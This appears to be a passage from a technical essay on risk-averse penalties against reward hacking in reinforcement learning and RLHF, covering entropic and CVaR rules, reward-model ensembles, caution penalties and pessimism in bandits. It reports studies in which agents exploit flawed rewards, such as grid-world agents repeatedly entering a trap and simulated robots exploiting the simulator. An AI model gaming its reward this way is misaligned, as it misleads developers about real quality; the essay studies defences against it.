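V_t = r_t + γ · CE_a(V_{t+1}).

The agent now uses the same a at every step, sticks to its plan, and can follow one fixed policy in a task with no set end. However, V is no longer the entropic value of the total reward. In step-0 units, the risk parameter at step t is a/γ^t, so the agent's aversion to later uncertainty grows at the same rate that discounting shrinks that uncertainty.

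The recursive value also depends on when the agent learns what its reward will be. Suppose a reward at step 100 is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, with γ = 0.99 and a = 0.1. The recursive value is 1.66 if the agent learns the reward at the first step and 1.39 if it learns it at the end. The entropic value of the discounted total is 1.66 in both cases. The recursive rule therefore satisfies adapted law invariance but violates Kupper and Schachermayer's assumption.

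Both versions are acceptable. If γ reflects a real chance that the task will end or a real preference for early rewards, it makes sense to care less about late errors. But developers often discount to make training more stable, and then the fading is unintended. In a task with a natural end, the developer can avoid the choice by setting γ = 1.

### Why a popular shortcut for CVaR fails

Some developers will still want the CVaR of the whole outcome, because it is easy to explain and doesn't depend on the unit of reward. Ordinary dynamic programming can't optimize it. One solution is to add the reward accumulated so far to the agent's state, which is correct but gives the algorithm an unbounded quantity to track. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the current risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1, and many later algorithms used this method. *On Dynamic Programming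 Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that the method can give the wrong answer however finely the algorithm divides up the risk levels.

In their counterexample, an agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 2 it always gets a reward of 10. In state 1 it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that gives 100 with probability 60% and −50 otherwise. With ε = 50%, the CVaR of the total reward is 0 if the agent takes the sure 0 and −14 if it gambles, so the best possible value is 0, but the shortcut gives 4.

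The method starts from a formula that is correct for a fixed policy. An imagined adversary puts weight w on state 1 and 1 − w on state 2, and the overall CVaR is the lowest weighted average of the two states' CVaRs that the adversary can get by choosing w. In this example, the CVaR for state 1 covers the worst fraction w of its outcomes. Against an agent that always takes the sure 0, the adversary chooses w = 1, which gives 0.

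The calculation is wrong because it lets the agent pick its action after the adversary has picked w. At w = 1, the agent would switch to the gamble and get its mean, 40. The adversary does best at w = 0.6, where the gamble and the sure 0 are both worth 0, and the result is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. No policy achieves 4, because w exists only inside the calculation and a real agent in state 1 can't react to it.

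Hau and colleagues show that a similar shortcut does work for the percentile rule. Its formula maximizes over ways to divide the risk level instead of minimizing, and swapping the order of two maximizations doesn't change the answer. Methods that track accumulated reward are also unaffected.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains when the error appears. The shortcut produces a policy whose actions depend on the tracked risk level. To reproduce the policy's true CVaR, the calculation has to assign a risk level to every point in the task. Those levels must both match the true worst case and lead the policy to take the actions it actually took. Sometimes no assignment does both, and the reported value is then too high. It is never too low, so the error always makes the policy look safer than it is.

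They also show that the method cannot produce a single policy that is optimal for every starting risk level, which was one of its main attractions. In a version of the same example with a third action, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all bring the agent to the same state with a tracked level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there. They advise training a separate policy for each risk level the developer cares about.

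### Reward errors that last the whole task

Researchers designed most of these methods for randomness in outcomes, with a new draw at each step, but a reward model's errors tend to persist. If it overrates confident-sounding code comments at step 1, it will also overrate them at step 10.

Suppose a task has T = 10 steps, the reward at each step is uncertain by a standard deviation of σ = 0.5, and a = 1. The variance rule subtracts aσ²/2 = 0.125 per step, or 1.25 in total. This is correct if the errors are independent. If one error affects every step equally, the total is uncertain by a standard deviation of 5, and the correct penalty is

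a(Tσ)²/2 = 12.5.

The step-by-step penalty is too small by a factor of T, so the longer the task, the worse the mistake.

The standard-deviation rule behaves differently. The table applies this rule with a multiple of 1. The table's last column is for an error that changes sign at every step and so cancels over the task.

| Rule | Sum of the penalties for each step | Penalty on the total, independent errors | Penalty on the total, same error at every step | Penalty on the total, alternating error |
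|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance (a = 1) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 1.6 | 5 | 0 |

Summing variance or entropic penalties over steps treats the reward model's errors at different steps as independent, just as it does across separate responses, whereas summing standard-deviation penalties treats them as perfectly positively correlated.

Osogami's example shows how badly a step-by-step rule can miss a shared risk. One option costs $1,000 today. The other has a single 4.75% chance of costing $1,000 a day for 20 days, and otherwise costs nothing. Many people would pay the $1,000 to avoid a possible $20,000 loss. But if an agent applies a utility function to each day's cost separately and adds up the results, the second option always counts as at most 95% as bad as the first, however risk-averse the function. An agent that applies the entropic rule to the total cost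 chooses the sure payment even at a = 0.006 per thousand dollars.

The same thing happens with outputs A and B. Over ten steps at a = 0.1, adding up the entropic value of each step gives 17.8 for always giving A and 15 for always giving B. But if each reward model is either right about A at every step or wrong at every step, always giving A yields a total of 30 or −20, which has an entropic value of −4.2. The best plan is then to give A once and B the other nine times, for a value of 15.28. Giving A twice is worth 15.05, and giving it three times is worth 14.2.

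So the value of giving A now depends on how often the agent has already given it. An ordinary value function misses this because it predicts future reward from the current state, which doesn't record past exposure to the error. The entropic rule is still time-consistent, but the agent has to apply it to the total reward as long as nothing reveals which reward models are right, because the uncertainty then lasts to the end of the task.

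With an ensemble, the developer can have each member score every step, add up each member's scores over the whole task, and apply the entropic rule to those totals. If the agent also needs a value function, its state should include each member's running total. With a Bayesian last layer it is enough to add up the features. If z_t is the feature vector at step t and H⁻¹ is the posterior covariance of the weights, the penalty is

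(a/2) · (Σ z_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ (Σ z_t).

This handles all the cases in the table, because features that repeat make the sum larger and features that point in opposite directions cancel.

A persistent error also changes the effect of discounting. Under the variance rule, giving A at step t adds a mean reward proportional to γ^t and a penalty proportional to γ^t times the agent's total exposure to the error over the whole task. The ratio of penalty to reward is the same at every step, so caution about a persistent error does not fade. An agent that uses aγ^t with an ordinary value function becomes less cautious about persistent errors over time, even though they accumulate.

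### Nested worst cases

Taking the worst case at every step errs in the opposite direction. Suppose one reward model scores coding steps at 2 and writing steps at 0, and another does the reverse. Both models score a task with five steps of each kind at 10, so its total is certain. A nested worst-case rule uses the second model for the coding steps and the first for the writing steps, so it values the task at 0. An agent following this rule would prefer an alternative of the same length that both models score at 0.5 per step, or 5 in total.

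This happens because the rule lets the adversary change the reward function at every step, although the agent faces a single unknown reward function. Taking the worst case over whole-task totals avoids the problem because the adversary has to pick one reward model and keep it. Nested worst cases are much easier to compute, so a developer might accept the extra caution. They make more sense when the standard can change during a task, for example when different people review different steps.

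### Averaging over outcomes first

Long tasks are also a problem for an agent that is averse only to reward uncertainty. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's formula for such an agent averages over outcomes before applying risk aversion, and it is not time-consistent.

In the earlier example of easy and hard requests, suppose a = 0.3. Before the agent sees the request, the plan to give A has only a 50% chance of leading to A, so its average total is 6.5 if the eight reward models are right about A and 4 if the other two are. The plan's entropic value is 5.83, compared with 5.75 for the plan to give B, so the agent plans to give A. Once the request turns out to be hard, the plan's whole reward depends on A. The agent now values A at 1.24, less than B's 1.5, and gives B.

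The developer can restore consistency by applying the entropic rule to both kinds of uncertainty together, but the agent then also penalizes ordinary bad luck, which averages out over many tasks. Alternatively, the agent can commit to the plan it made at the start. Siniscalchi's defence of ambiguity aversion lacked this commitment, but a trained policy has it almost automatically, because it carries out whatever training favoured and doesn't optimize again in the middle of a task. The inconsistency matters for agents that search for a new plan at every step, and for training methods that estimate values by working backward.

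### Single replies, long tasks and repeated retraining

For a chatbot that writes one reply and gets one score, time-consistency doesn't matter, so the developer can choose the penalty formula on other grounds. If the reward model scores sentences or reasoning steps separately, the developer should add up each ensemble member's scores over the whole reply before computing the penalty, because a member that overrates one sentence will probably overrate the next.

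For an agent that takes many steps, the entropic rule on whole-task totals is the best default. The developer should set the value of a for the total, since a value that suits one step may be far too cautious for a hundred steps that share an error. Training methods that score complete runs of a task can use the penalized total directly, without backward recursion. If the agent does need the recursion, the developer can check it by computing the penalty both step by step and on the total for a sample of finished runs. If the two results are similar, the errors are roughly independent and the simple recursion is adequate. If the penalty on the total is several times larger, the recursion does not account for an error that the steps share.

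A developer who prefers CVaR can either apply it recursively at each step, with an ε chosen for the number of steps, or apply it once to the whole outcome and track accumulated reward. If the reward error persists across steps, the second option again requires a separate running total for each reward model. Tracking risk levels instead of accumulated reward is safe only for evaluating a policy whose actions don't depend on those levels.

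Retraining adds more steps each time the developer updates the reward model and trains the policy again, perhaps every few weeks. A new reward model shares many of the old one's flaws if both came from the same annotators or base model. If a flaw survives three rounds, three times as many responses depend on it, and applying an entropic rule to all of them together has the same effect as tripling the risk parameter on each response. The developer should therefore set the penalty for the whole period until someone is likely to find the flaw, rather than for a single round.

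The value of *a*, in common units, and the comparison point should stay the same between rounds. Otherwise the policy may reverse itself for reasons unrelated to what people want. But if it reverses because of new labels, the agent has learned something and ought to change its plan.

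## Testing whether the penalty reduces reward hacking

A penalty with good theory behind it can still make an agent's outputs worse, so the developer has to test it against a measure of true reward that is independent of both the reward model and the penalty. Checkable answers to mathematics problems are ideal, and human judgements are next best. Many researchers, including Gao and colleagues, instead use a large "gold" reward model, but it may share errors with the smaller models.

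The test also has to push optimization past the point where an agent without the penalty starts to get worse. Before that point there is little hacking to prevent, so the penalty will look useless. The developer should repeat the test at several values of the risk parameter a, including zero. With an ensemble, an agent with a set to zero optimizes the average of the same reward models. Comparing a penalized ensemble with a single reward model would mix the benefit of averaging with the benefit of caution.

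Finally, the uncertainty penalty has to beat a well-chosen KL penalty, because most developers already use one. Best-of-n sampling makes the comparison easy, because using the same n for two scores puts the same limit on how far each can move the policy. The KL divergence from the starting policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.2 for n = 512, regardless of which score selects the response.

Small differences take a lot of data to detect. At around 80% accuracy, a developer needs about 3,200 prompts per setting for a two-point gain to equal two standard errors. Testing both settings on the same prompts usually reduces this number.

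### Ensembles under increasing optimization

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of this kind on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. These models differed only in random seed and most often had 44 million parameters. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to approximate how often human annotators disagree.

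One experiment compared three ensemble rules (mean, worst-case and variance) with a single reward model, using best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500. With clean labels, all three rules reached final gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average single model's. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75%. Much of the improvement came from averaging, since the mean rule also beat the single model. The benefit of caution appeared with noisy labels, where the gold score eventually fell under the mean rule but not under the worst-case or variance rules.

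Coste and colleagues also trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. Here the worst-case and variance rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated the rest, with no notable loss of quality. A KL penalty on its own needed a coefficient of 0.2 to do the same, and the final gold score was much lower. This is the study's most useful result for a developer because it shows that the two penalties have different effects. The weak KL penalty left the policy room to improve, while the ensemble kept it away from responses that a single model overrated.

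The size of the variance penalty mattered little, and most reasonable values worked. The best for best-of-n sampling was 0.5 times the variance (a = 1). In one PPO experiment, Coste and colleagues used 0.1 times the variance (a = 0.2) with a KL coefficient β of 0.01. Hahami and colleagues propose a default of a = 1/β, which would have set a to 100 in that experiment, 500 times the value used.

An ensemble of four members did noticeably better than an ensemble of three, but a fifth member added little. The gains also persisted with larger reward models and more data.

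The setup favours ensembles in one respect, because randomly flipped labels don't consistently reward any kind of response. Real annotators may consistently overrate confident or long answers, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies still exploit errors that all members of an ensemble share.

### Caution on mathematics problems

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a penalty that needs only one reward model. It reverses a method that researchers use to make agents explore. A "curious" agent earns a bonus wherever a neural network fails to predict what it finds, since the failure suggests that the agent is somewhere new. Yu and colleagues turn the bonus into a penalty, which they call *caution*:

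1. Take the frozen reward model's internal features for a response, usually the output of its tenth layer. Call them T(x, y).
2. Sample ordinary responses from the policy and train a second network, P, to predict those features. This step requires prompts but no labels.
3. For each new response, compute the squared prediction error, ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖². The error tends to be small for typical responses and large for unusual ones.
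4. Subtract a multiple of the error from the reward model's score and pick the response with the highest result.

They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, to answer grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Each answer was either right or wrong, so the measure of true reward didn't depend on another learned model. They put the reward and the prediction error on the same scale, then varied the weight λ on the error from 0, which leaves only the reward, to 1, which ignores the reward.

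| Weight λ on caution | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 | Accuracy at n = 512, predicting random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward only) | 78.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 (reward ignored) | 81.3% | 79.8% | 72.9% |

At n = 512, a penalty weight of 0.8 raised accuracy by 9.8 points. That overstates the practical benefit, because a developer who noticed accuracy declining as n grew could have generated fewer responses. Compared with the reward model's best accuracy at any n, the gain is 2.1 points.

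More surprisingly, in the bottom row, an agent that ignored the reward model and picked the most predictable response got 8.6 of the 9.8 points. The reward model contributed only the remaining 1.2, and 0.8 in a separate comparison on the same benchmark.

Part of the explanation is formatting. The prompt asked for the final number after four hash marks, and Yu and colleagues note that many responses contained the right answer but not in this format. Caution filtered out these responses. In one of their examples, the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was a long, wrong calculation about laundry that ignored the format. Caution moved it to 996th. On another problem, caution moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. A few lines of code could also have rejected badly formatted answers, so a stricter test would apply that filter to every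 method before comparing them.

How well caution worked depended on which features the second network had to predict. When it predicted the output of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at n = 512 never rose above 74.9%. One large predictor had about half the prediction error of a small one, but its accuracy at n = 512 was lower (80.2% compared with 82.2%). Yu and colleagues think the large network had also learned to predict the features of unusual responses, which made its prediction error less useful for identifying them.

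They also compared caution with methods that limit how far selection can move from the starting policy's distribution. Caution was more stable at large n than standard best-of-n sampling, and combining caution with those methods gave about the same stability as caution alone.

### A reward model that adds little

Yu and colleagues then used the same network they had trained on GSM8K on harder problems from MATH-500, which contains more difficult mathematics, and BigBench-Hard, which covers many other kinds of reasoning. The table gives accuracy at n = 512.

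| Benchmark | Reward only | Reward and caution | Caution only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On BigBench-Hard, selecting answers by reward alone reached 17.3% accuracy at its best but fell to 1.7% under heavy optimization (n = 512), where a very high reward was evidence that an answer was wrong. Combining the reward with caution recovered some of the loss, but ignoring the reward recovered twice as much.

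This does not support extreme risk aversion. Under a rule that subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each response's score, an infinite multiple makes the agent choose the least uncertain response regardless of its score. The agent then favors responses typical of the starting policy, which works only as far as typical answers tend to be right. On BigBench-Hard, choosing by uncertainty alone peaked at 22.9% and was at 22.1% with 512 samples, so sampling more responses beyond the peak did not help.

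If the best setting in a sweep ignores the reward, the developer should replace or retrain the reward model. Every sweep should include a setting that ignores the reward. Without one, a developer would see accuracy on BigBench-Hard rise from 1.7% to 11.0% and conclude that the penalty had fixed the reward model. Majority voting on the final answer would be another useful control, since it also ignores the reward and needs no extra training.

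The results also show that a good weight for one kind of prompt can be wrong for another. A weight of 0.8 was best on GSM8K, where the reward model still helped a little. A chatbot gets both kinds of prompts, so the developer should report results for each separately.

### Traps in grid worlds and simulated robots

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) tested agents that act over many steps. In a small grid world, an agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal, loses 0.1 per step, and gets 4 points whenever it enters a trap that is bad under the true reward. An ordinary agent learns to visit the trap over and over.

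Singha's agent divides the estimated value μ of each action by a factor that grows with uncertainty:

μ / (1 + λ(0.5σ_m + 0.5σ_h)).

Here σ_m is the disagreement among five value estimates, and σ_h is the disagreement among three simulated annotators. On the largest grid, with λ = 2, the agent entered traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, compared with 4,289.5 for a standard deep learning agent, a 93.6% reduction. Singha also reports a 93.7% reduction compared with simple Q-learning. The agent's observed reward was also far lower, at 1.23 against 165.87, as expected for an agent that gives up the trap's points.

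However, the test favored the method because one of the simulated annotators gave much noisier ratings in the trap than elsewhere, which made the uncertainty high exactly where the reward was wrong. Without the annotators' disagreement, the agent on the smallest grid entered the trap about 4 times per episode, compared with 16 for the ordinary agent and almost none for the full method. If real annotators all fell for the trap, their ratings would not show this disagreement.

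Other conservative methods did no better than the standard agent, probably because the agents had visited the traps so often that nothing about them was unfamiliar. With one method, which penalizes actions missing from the agent's data, the agent entered the traps 4,366.6 times.

It is also unclear how well the cautious agent did its job. On the smallest grid its true return was −4.0, what an agent would get by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal, but its observed return was 9.1, about what it would get by going straight to the goal. These figures are hard to reconcile. Singha defines the "alignment gap" as the difference between the two returns, which would be 13.1, but reports it as 3.2.

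Dividing a negative value by the uncertainty factor makes a bad action look better. For example, a value of −4 divided by a factor of 2 becomes −2. This flaw is mostly hidden in the grid world, and Singha's proofs assume that values are positive. But a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a developer should subtract the penalty instead.

Singha also trained simulated robots to walk. In the Walker2d environment, ordinary agents reached returns of about 350, while the cautious one stayed near 110. A separate policy that Singha had trained with a penalty on jerky joint movements averaged 108, and Singha treats returns far above that level as a sign that the robot is exploiting the simulator. This is plausible, but a robot with a faster, sound gait would also count as hacking. The cautious agent's lower peak reward is an improvement only if the ordinary agents earned the extra reward by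 exploiting the simulator.

### Guarding against every correlated reward

The methods so far need some estimate of where the reward model is wrong. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the learned reward has a correlation ρ with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy. They then train the agent against the worst true reward that fits this assumption. The calculation is short if all rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy:

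1. Write the true reward as ρ times the learned reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an unknown part Z, which is uncorrelated with the learned reward.
2. Let G be the trained policy's average learned reward. Let D be its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, which is the reference policy's average of (w − 1)², where w is how many times as often the trained policy takes an action in a given situation.
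3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the trained policy's average of Z can be as low as −√(D − G²). Its guaranteed true reward is therefore

ρG − √(1 − ρ²) · √(D − G²).

Suppose D = 4 and training raises the learned reward by one standard deviation, so G = 1. With ρ = 0.9, the guarantee is 0.15, slightly better than the reference policy's 0. With ρ = 0.4, it is −1.19, and the agent would do better not to train that far.

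This penalty is closer to a KL penalty than to an uncertainty penalty. It depends on how far the policy has moved and how much learned reward it gained, and it isn't reduced in regions where the reward model is reliable.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control, a tomato-watering game and RLHF. They compared it with an earlier method that also penalizes the chi-squared divergence. Their method had higher worst-case returns, but its true reward was only competitive. This is unsurprising because the method optimizes worst-case return. In the RLHF test, a reward-model ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy.

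They also calculated worst-case returns after excluding runs in which a policy did something the reference policy never does, and reported separately how often this happened. The learned reward is least trustworthy in those runs, so a developer should give their frequency as much weight as the returns.

The correlation ρ plays the same role as a risk parameter and is just as hard to choose. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. A version that assumed the true reward was a weighted sum of known features did well when the features were correct, but lost its advantage when the true reward included a feature not on the list, such as the political cost of pandemic restrictions.

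### Pessimism without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a policy directly on preference comparisons. It uses the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem, where β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt. The policy therefore has an implicit reward, which it can overoptimize just as it can an explicit reward.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) apply the worst-case rule to these implicit rewards. They split the comparisons into separate parts and train a policy on each. For each response, they adjust each policy's probability for the arbitrary constants and take the lowest. They then rescale these minimums across responses to sum to one.

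Suppose one policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 50% and 40%. Without the adjustment, the lowest values are 10%, 30% and 10%, which scale to probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% in the combined policy. It favours B, the only response that is fairly likely under both policies. To sample from the combined policy, the developer can draw a response from either policy and accept it with a probability equal to the response's lowest value divided by its probability under the policy it was drawn from. This takes two draws on average here, and more when the policies disagree more.

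In experiments with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary DPO improved for the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then got much worse. Stopping at the lowest validation loss didn't solve this, because the loss was a poor guide to response quality. The ensemble's results rose and then held steady. At its best epoch, it won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting Llama model, while two other methods designed to prevent overoptimization won 70.7% and 69.7%. On Mistral, another open-weight model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. These runs used a faster approximation that combines the policies one token at a time.

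Two or three policies were enough to stop the decline, and on two of the models, using more made the results worse. Barla and colleagues attribute this to each policy getting a smaller share of the data. The minimum also becomes more pessimistic with every added policy, so the number of policies acts partly as a risk parameter and needs its own sweep.

A developer can also fine-tune the reward model itself to be pessimistic, as Xu and colleagues (2025) do in work cited by Hahami and colleagues. The natural control is the same reward model before that fine-tuning, with the KL coefficient tuned separately for each version.

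### When the penalty helps and when it hurts

In the successful tests, the reward model's errors lay mostly where the uncertainty signal was high. Yu and colleagues' theory of caution assumes that the reward model is exactly right about some features of a response and wrong only about others, and that the second network's error measures those others. Under these assumptions, as the number of samples grows, the reward of the response caution selects falls short of the best available response's reward by a negligible fraction, which isn't true of ordinary best-of-n sampling.

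A small example shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose a reward model scores a response by adding two independent features, one familiar and one unusual, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the best of 512 responses, either by score alone or by score minus the absolute value of the unusual feature. The table gives the average true reward of the response it picks.

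| True value of the unusual feature | No penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Worth nothing | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Worth what the reward model gives it | 4.3 | 3.6 |

The penalty gains about 0.7 points if the unusual feature is an error and loses about as much if it is a real merit. The agent can't tell the two cases apart because the scores and the uncertainty are the same in both. For example, a new proof technique and a new way of flattering the user may look equally unfamiliar.

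The developer needs human labels to tell the two cases apart, but can skip the many prompts where the agent picks the same response with and without the penalty. On the rest, people can compare the two responses. If they prefer the one chosen with the penalty in 60% of 400 pairs, with a standard error of about 2.5 points, the penalty is helping, while a result of 40% would mean it is making the agent reject good answers. The developer should run this test separately for each type of task, since a penalty might help with factual questions and hurt creative writing.

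### Symptoms of a wrong setting

Without a full sweep, a developer can still learn a lot by tracking the reward model's score, the trusted score and the average uncertainty of the agent's outputs during training.

| Observation as optimization increases | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward score rises, trusted score falls, uncertainty climbs | Penalty too small | Raise a |
| Reward score rises, trusted score falls, uncertainty stays low | Errors that the uncertainty estimate misses | Collect new labels or change the estimate |
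| Neither score moves much, and outputs stay close to the reference policy's | Penalty too large | Lower a, after checking that the KL penalty isn't the cause |
| Ignoring the reward works as well as using it | Penalty too large, or a poor reward model | Test the reward model alone with small n |
| People prefer the responses that the penalty rejects | Good answers that are merely unusual | Lower a or label more such answers |

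The ensemble experiments by Coste and colleagues illustrate the first row. With noisy labels, the variance among the reward models grew to about 2.5 times its starting level when the policy trained on their average, but only to about 1.2 times with a variance penalty at a = 0.2. The variance is easy to log, so it can serve as an early warning between rounds of human labelling. It would not have revealed the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found, which belong in the second row.

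In Singha's grid world, the agent sometimes went back to the trap when λ was below 2, and it explored less and earned lower returns when λ was above 10. An agent that has stopped exploring also stays out of traps, so it is easy to mistake for a safe one. The developer should therefore count completed tasks as well as avoided failures.

The fourth row is ambiguous, but a test at small n usually resolves the ambiguity. If choosing the best of two or four responses by reward alone beats choosing at random, the reward model contains useful information and the penalty is outweighing it. If it doesn't, changing the value of a won't help.

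## Keeping the agent able to learn

A penalty that reduces reward hacking can also stop the reward model from improving. Developers usually collect new comparisons from the agent's responses. If the agent avoids a kind of response because its reward is uncertain, annotators never see that kind, and the reward stays uncertain.

### The exploration trap

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a known option worth exactly 1.0 and an untried one whose value has a normal posterior with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 1.0. At a = 1, the untried option's certainty equivalent is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the agent picks the known option. Because this teaches it nothing about the untried option, it makes the same choice in every later round.

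If a single trial revealed the untried option's true value, the agent could then keep the better option. The agent would average 1.51 points per later round, because the untried option has a 58% chance of being better and the agent could drop it otherwise. Over 100 rounds, the trial would raise the expected total by about 50 points.

The trap also makes the agent's lasting mistakes mostly undervaluations. If the agent overrates an option and can observe the true reward, it tries the option and discovers the mistake. But it never tries an option it underrates, so it never corrects that mistake.

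A far-sighted agent could apply the entropic rule to its total reward over all rounds, which would count the benefit of what it learns. This helps only if a is fairly small.

| Risk parameter a | Rounds needed before one trial is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 1 | no number is enough |

The cutoff is near a = 0.95. Exponential utility has an upper bound, so when a is above the cutoff, even an unlimited future gain can't make up for the chance that the one trial goes badly.

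### Fixed data and new data

Researchers study this problem with *bandits*, in which an agent chooses among several options, called arms, whose average rewards it doesn't know. In *offline* learning the agent has a fixed dataset, and in *online* learning it observes the reward of each arm it picks. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard advice to raise the estimates for uncertain arms online, so that the agent collects data about those arms, and to lower them offline, where it can't collect more data.

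A short argument explains both halves of this advice. Suppose each arm's true value lies within b of its estimate, where b is larger for arms with less data.

- A pessimistic agent picks the arm with the highest lower bound. That arm is worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best arm's lower bound. The best arm's lower bound is at most 2b below its true value, so the agent loses at most twice the *best* arm's margin.
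- An optimistic agent picks the arm with the highest upper bound, which is at least as high as the best arm's true value. The chosen arm is worth at most 2b less than its own upper bound, so the agent loses at most twice the *chosen* arm's margin.

With fixed data, the optimistic agent tends to choose arms with large margins, so its guarantee is weak. If the agent can observe the results of its choices, each choice shrinks the chosen arm's margin, so the large losses are temporary. The pessimistic agent's guarantee depends on the best arm's margin, which never shrinks if the agent never picks that arm.

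*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extends the pessimistic guarantee to tasks with many steps. If the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, the agent falls short of the best policy by at most twice the total penalty along that policy's path. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the penalty has the same form as the standard deviation from a Bayesian last layer. It is also the usual online exploration bonus with its sign reversed, much as Yu and colleagues' caution penalty reverses a curiosity bonus. Jin and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can beat this one by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

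They argue that pessimism helps because the agent's choice and its estimates depend on the same noise, which they call *spurious correlation*. For example, suppose one arm is worth 0.5 and has 100 observations, while ten others are worth 0 and have one observation each, with a noise standard deviation of 1. An agent that picks the arm with the highest average chooses a worthless one about 97% of the time. If it first subtracts three standard errors from each average, it does so less than 1% of the time.

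This is the optimizer's curse again, and an agent with the right prior could correct for it without a penalty. Jin and colleagues' result has the advantage of needing no prior, but it requires a penalty at least as large as the error everywhere. An ensemble whose members share a mistake doesn't provide one.

*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) considers an agent that starts with a dataset and then acts for T rounds. If the least-tested arm has m observations in the dataset, the pessimistic agent's worst-case regret grows like T/√m. The optimistic agent's eventually grows like √(KT), where K is the number of arms. With ten arms, m = 25 and 10,000 rounds, these formulas give 2,000 for the pessimistic agent and 316 for the optimistic one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The pessimistic agent's worst case is the exploration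 trap, where the best arm has the least data and the other arms have no noise. If the agent doesn't pick the best arm in the first round, it never will.

Optimism can be the worse choice over short periods. An optimistic agent with only one round may choose an untried arm, even if the data already show a good one. When the data cover the arms unevenly, a pessimistic agent has the better short-run guarantee relative to the policy that collected the data.

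A chatbot developer faces both problems. During a training run, the reward model is fixed and the true reward is hidden, so the argument for pessimism applies. Between runs, the developer can collect new labels and needs some optimism when choosing which responses to label.

### When optimism wins offline

Even with fixed data, pessimism is not always best. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study agents that pick the arm with the highest value of

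average reward + α/√n,

where n is the arm's number of observations. A negative α is pessimistic and a positive one is optimistic. They prove that every α within a range centred on zero, including zero itself, has almost the lowest possible worst-case regret. They also prove that no method is close to the best on every problem. If a method does as well as possible on one problem, there is another where its regret is far larger than it needs to be.

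Which agent does better depends on what the data cover. If the data contain many observations of a good arm and few of the bad ones, the pessimistic agent picks the good arm, while the optimistic one may pick a barely tested bad arm. If the data cover all the bad arms and miss the good ones, the optimistic agent does better because it picks an untested arm.

The second situation is rarer when there are many arms. If five of ten arms, chosen at random, have plenty of data, Xiao and colleagues' regret bound is lower for the pessimistic agent at least 99.6% of the time. With two arms and plenty of data on one, they guarantee only 50%. These figures compare bounds rather than actual regret, but their simulations showed the same trend. Pessimism is also nearly optimal if we judge regret relative to how hard it is to predict the best arm's value.

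*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) treats the problem-by-problem comparison as unsettled because existing results mainly cover data that often include good options. That assumption is reasonable for most reward models, since their training comparisons usually come from a policy that already gives decent answers, and the agent searches over a huge number of responses. It is less reasonable for tasks where the starting policy rarely succeeds. On those tasks, a pessimistic agent may keep giving mediocre answers.

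### How risk aversion slows learning

Risk aversion can slow learning even for an agent that explores well. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) prove this for an agent that applies the entropic rule to the random total reward of a task with H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If an algorithm's regret grows with the square root of learning time, it must also grow exponentially with aH. The guarantees for their own two algorithms include an extra factor of roughly exp(aH²), which is about 5 × 10²¹ for a = 0.5 and H = 10.

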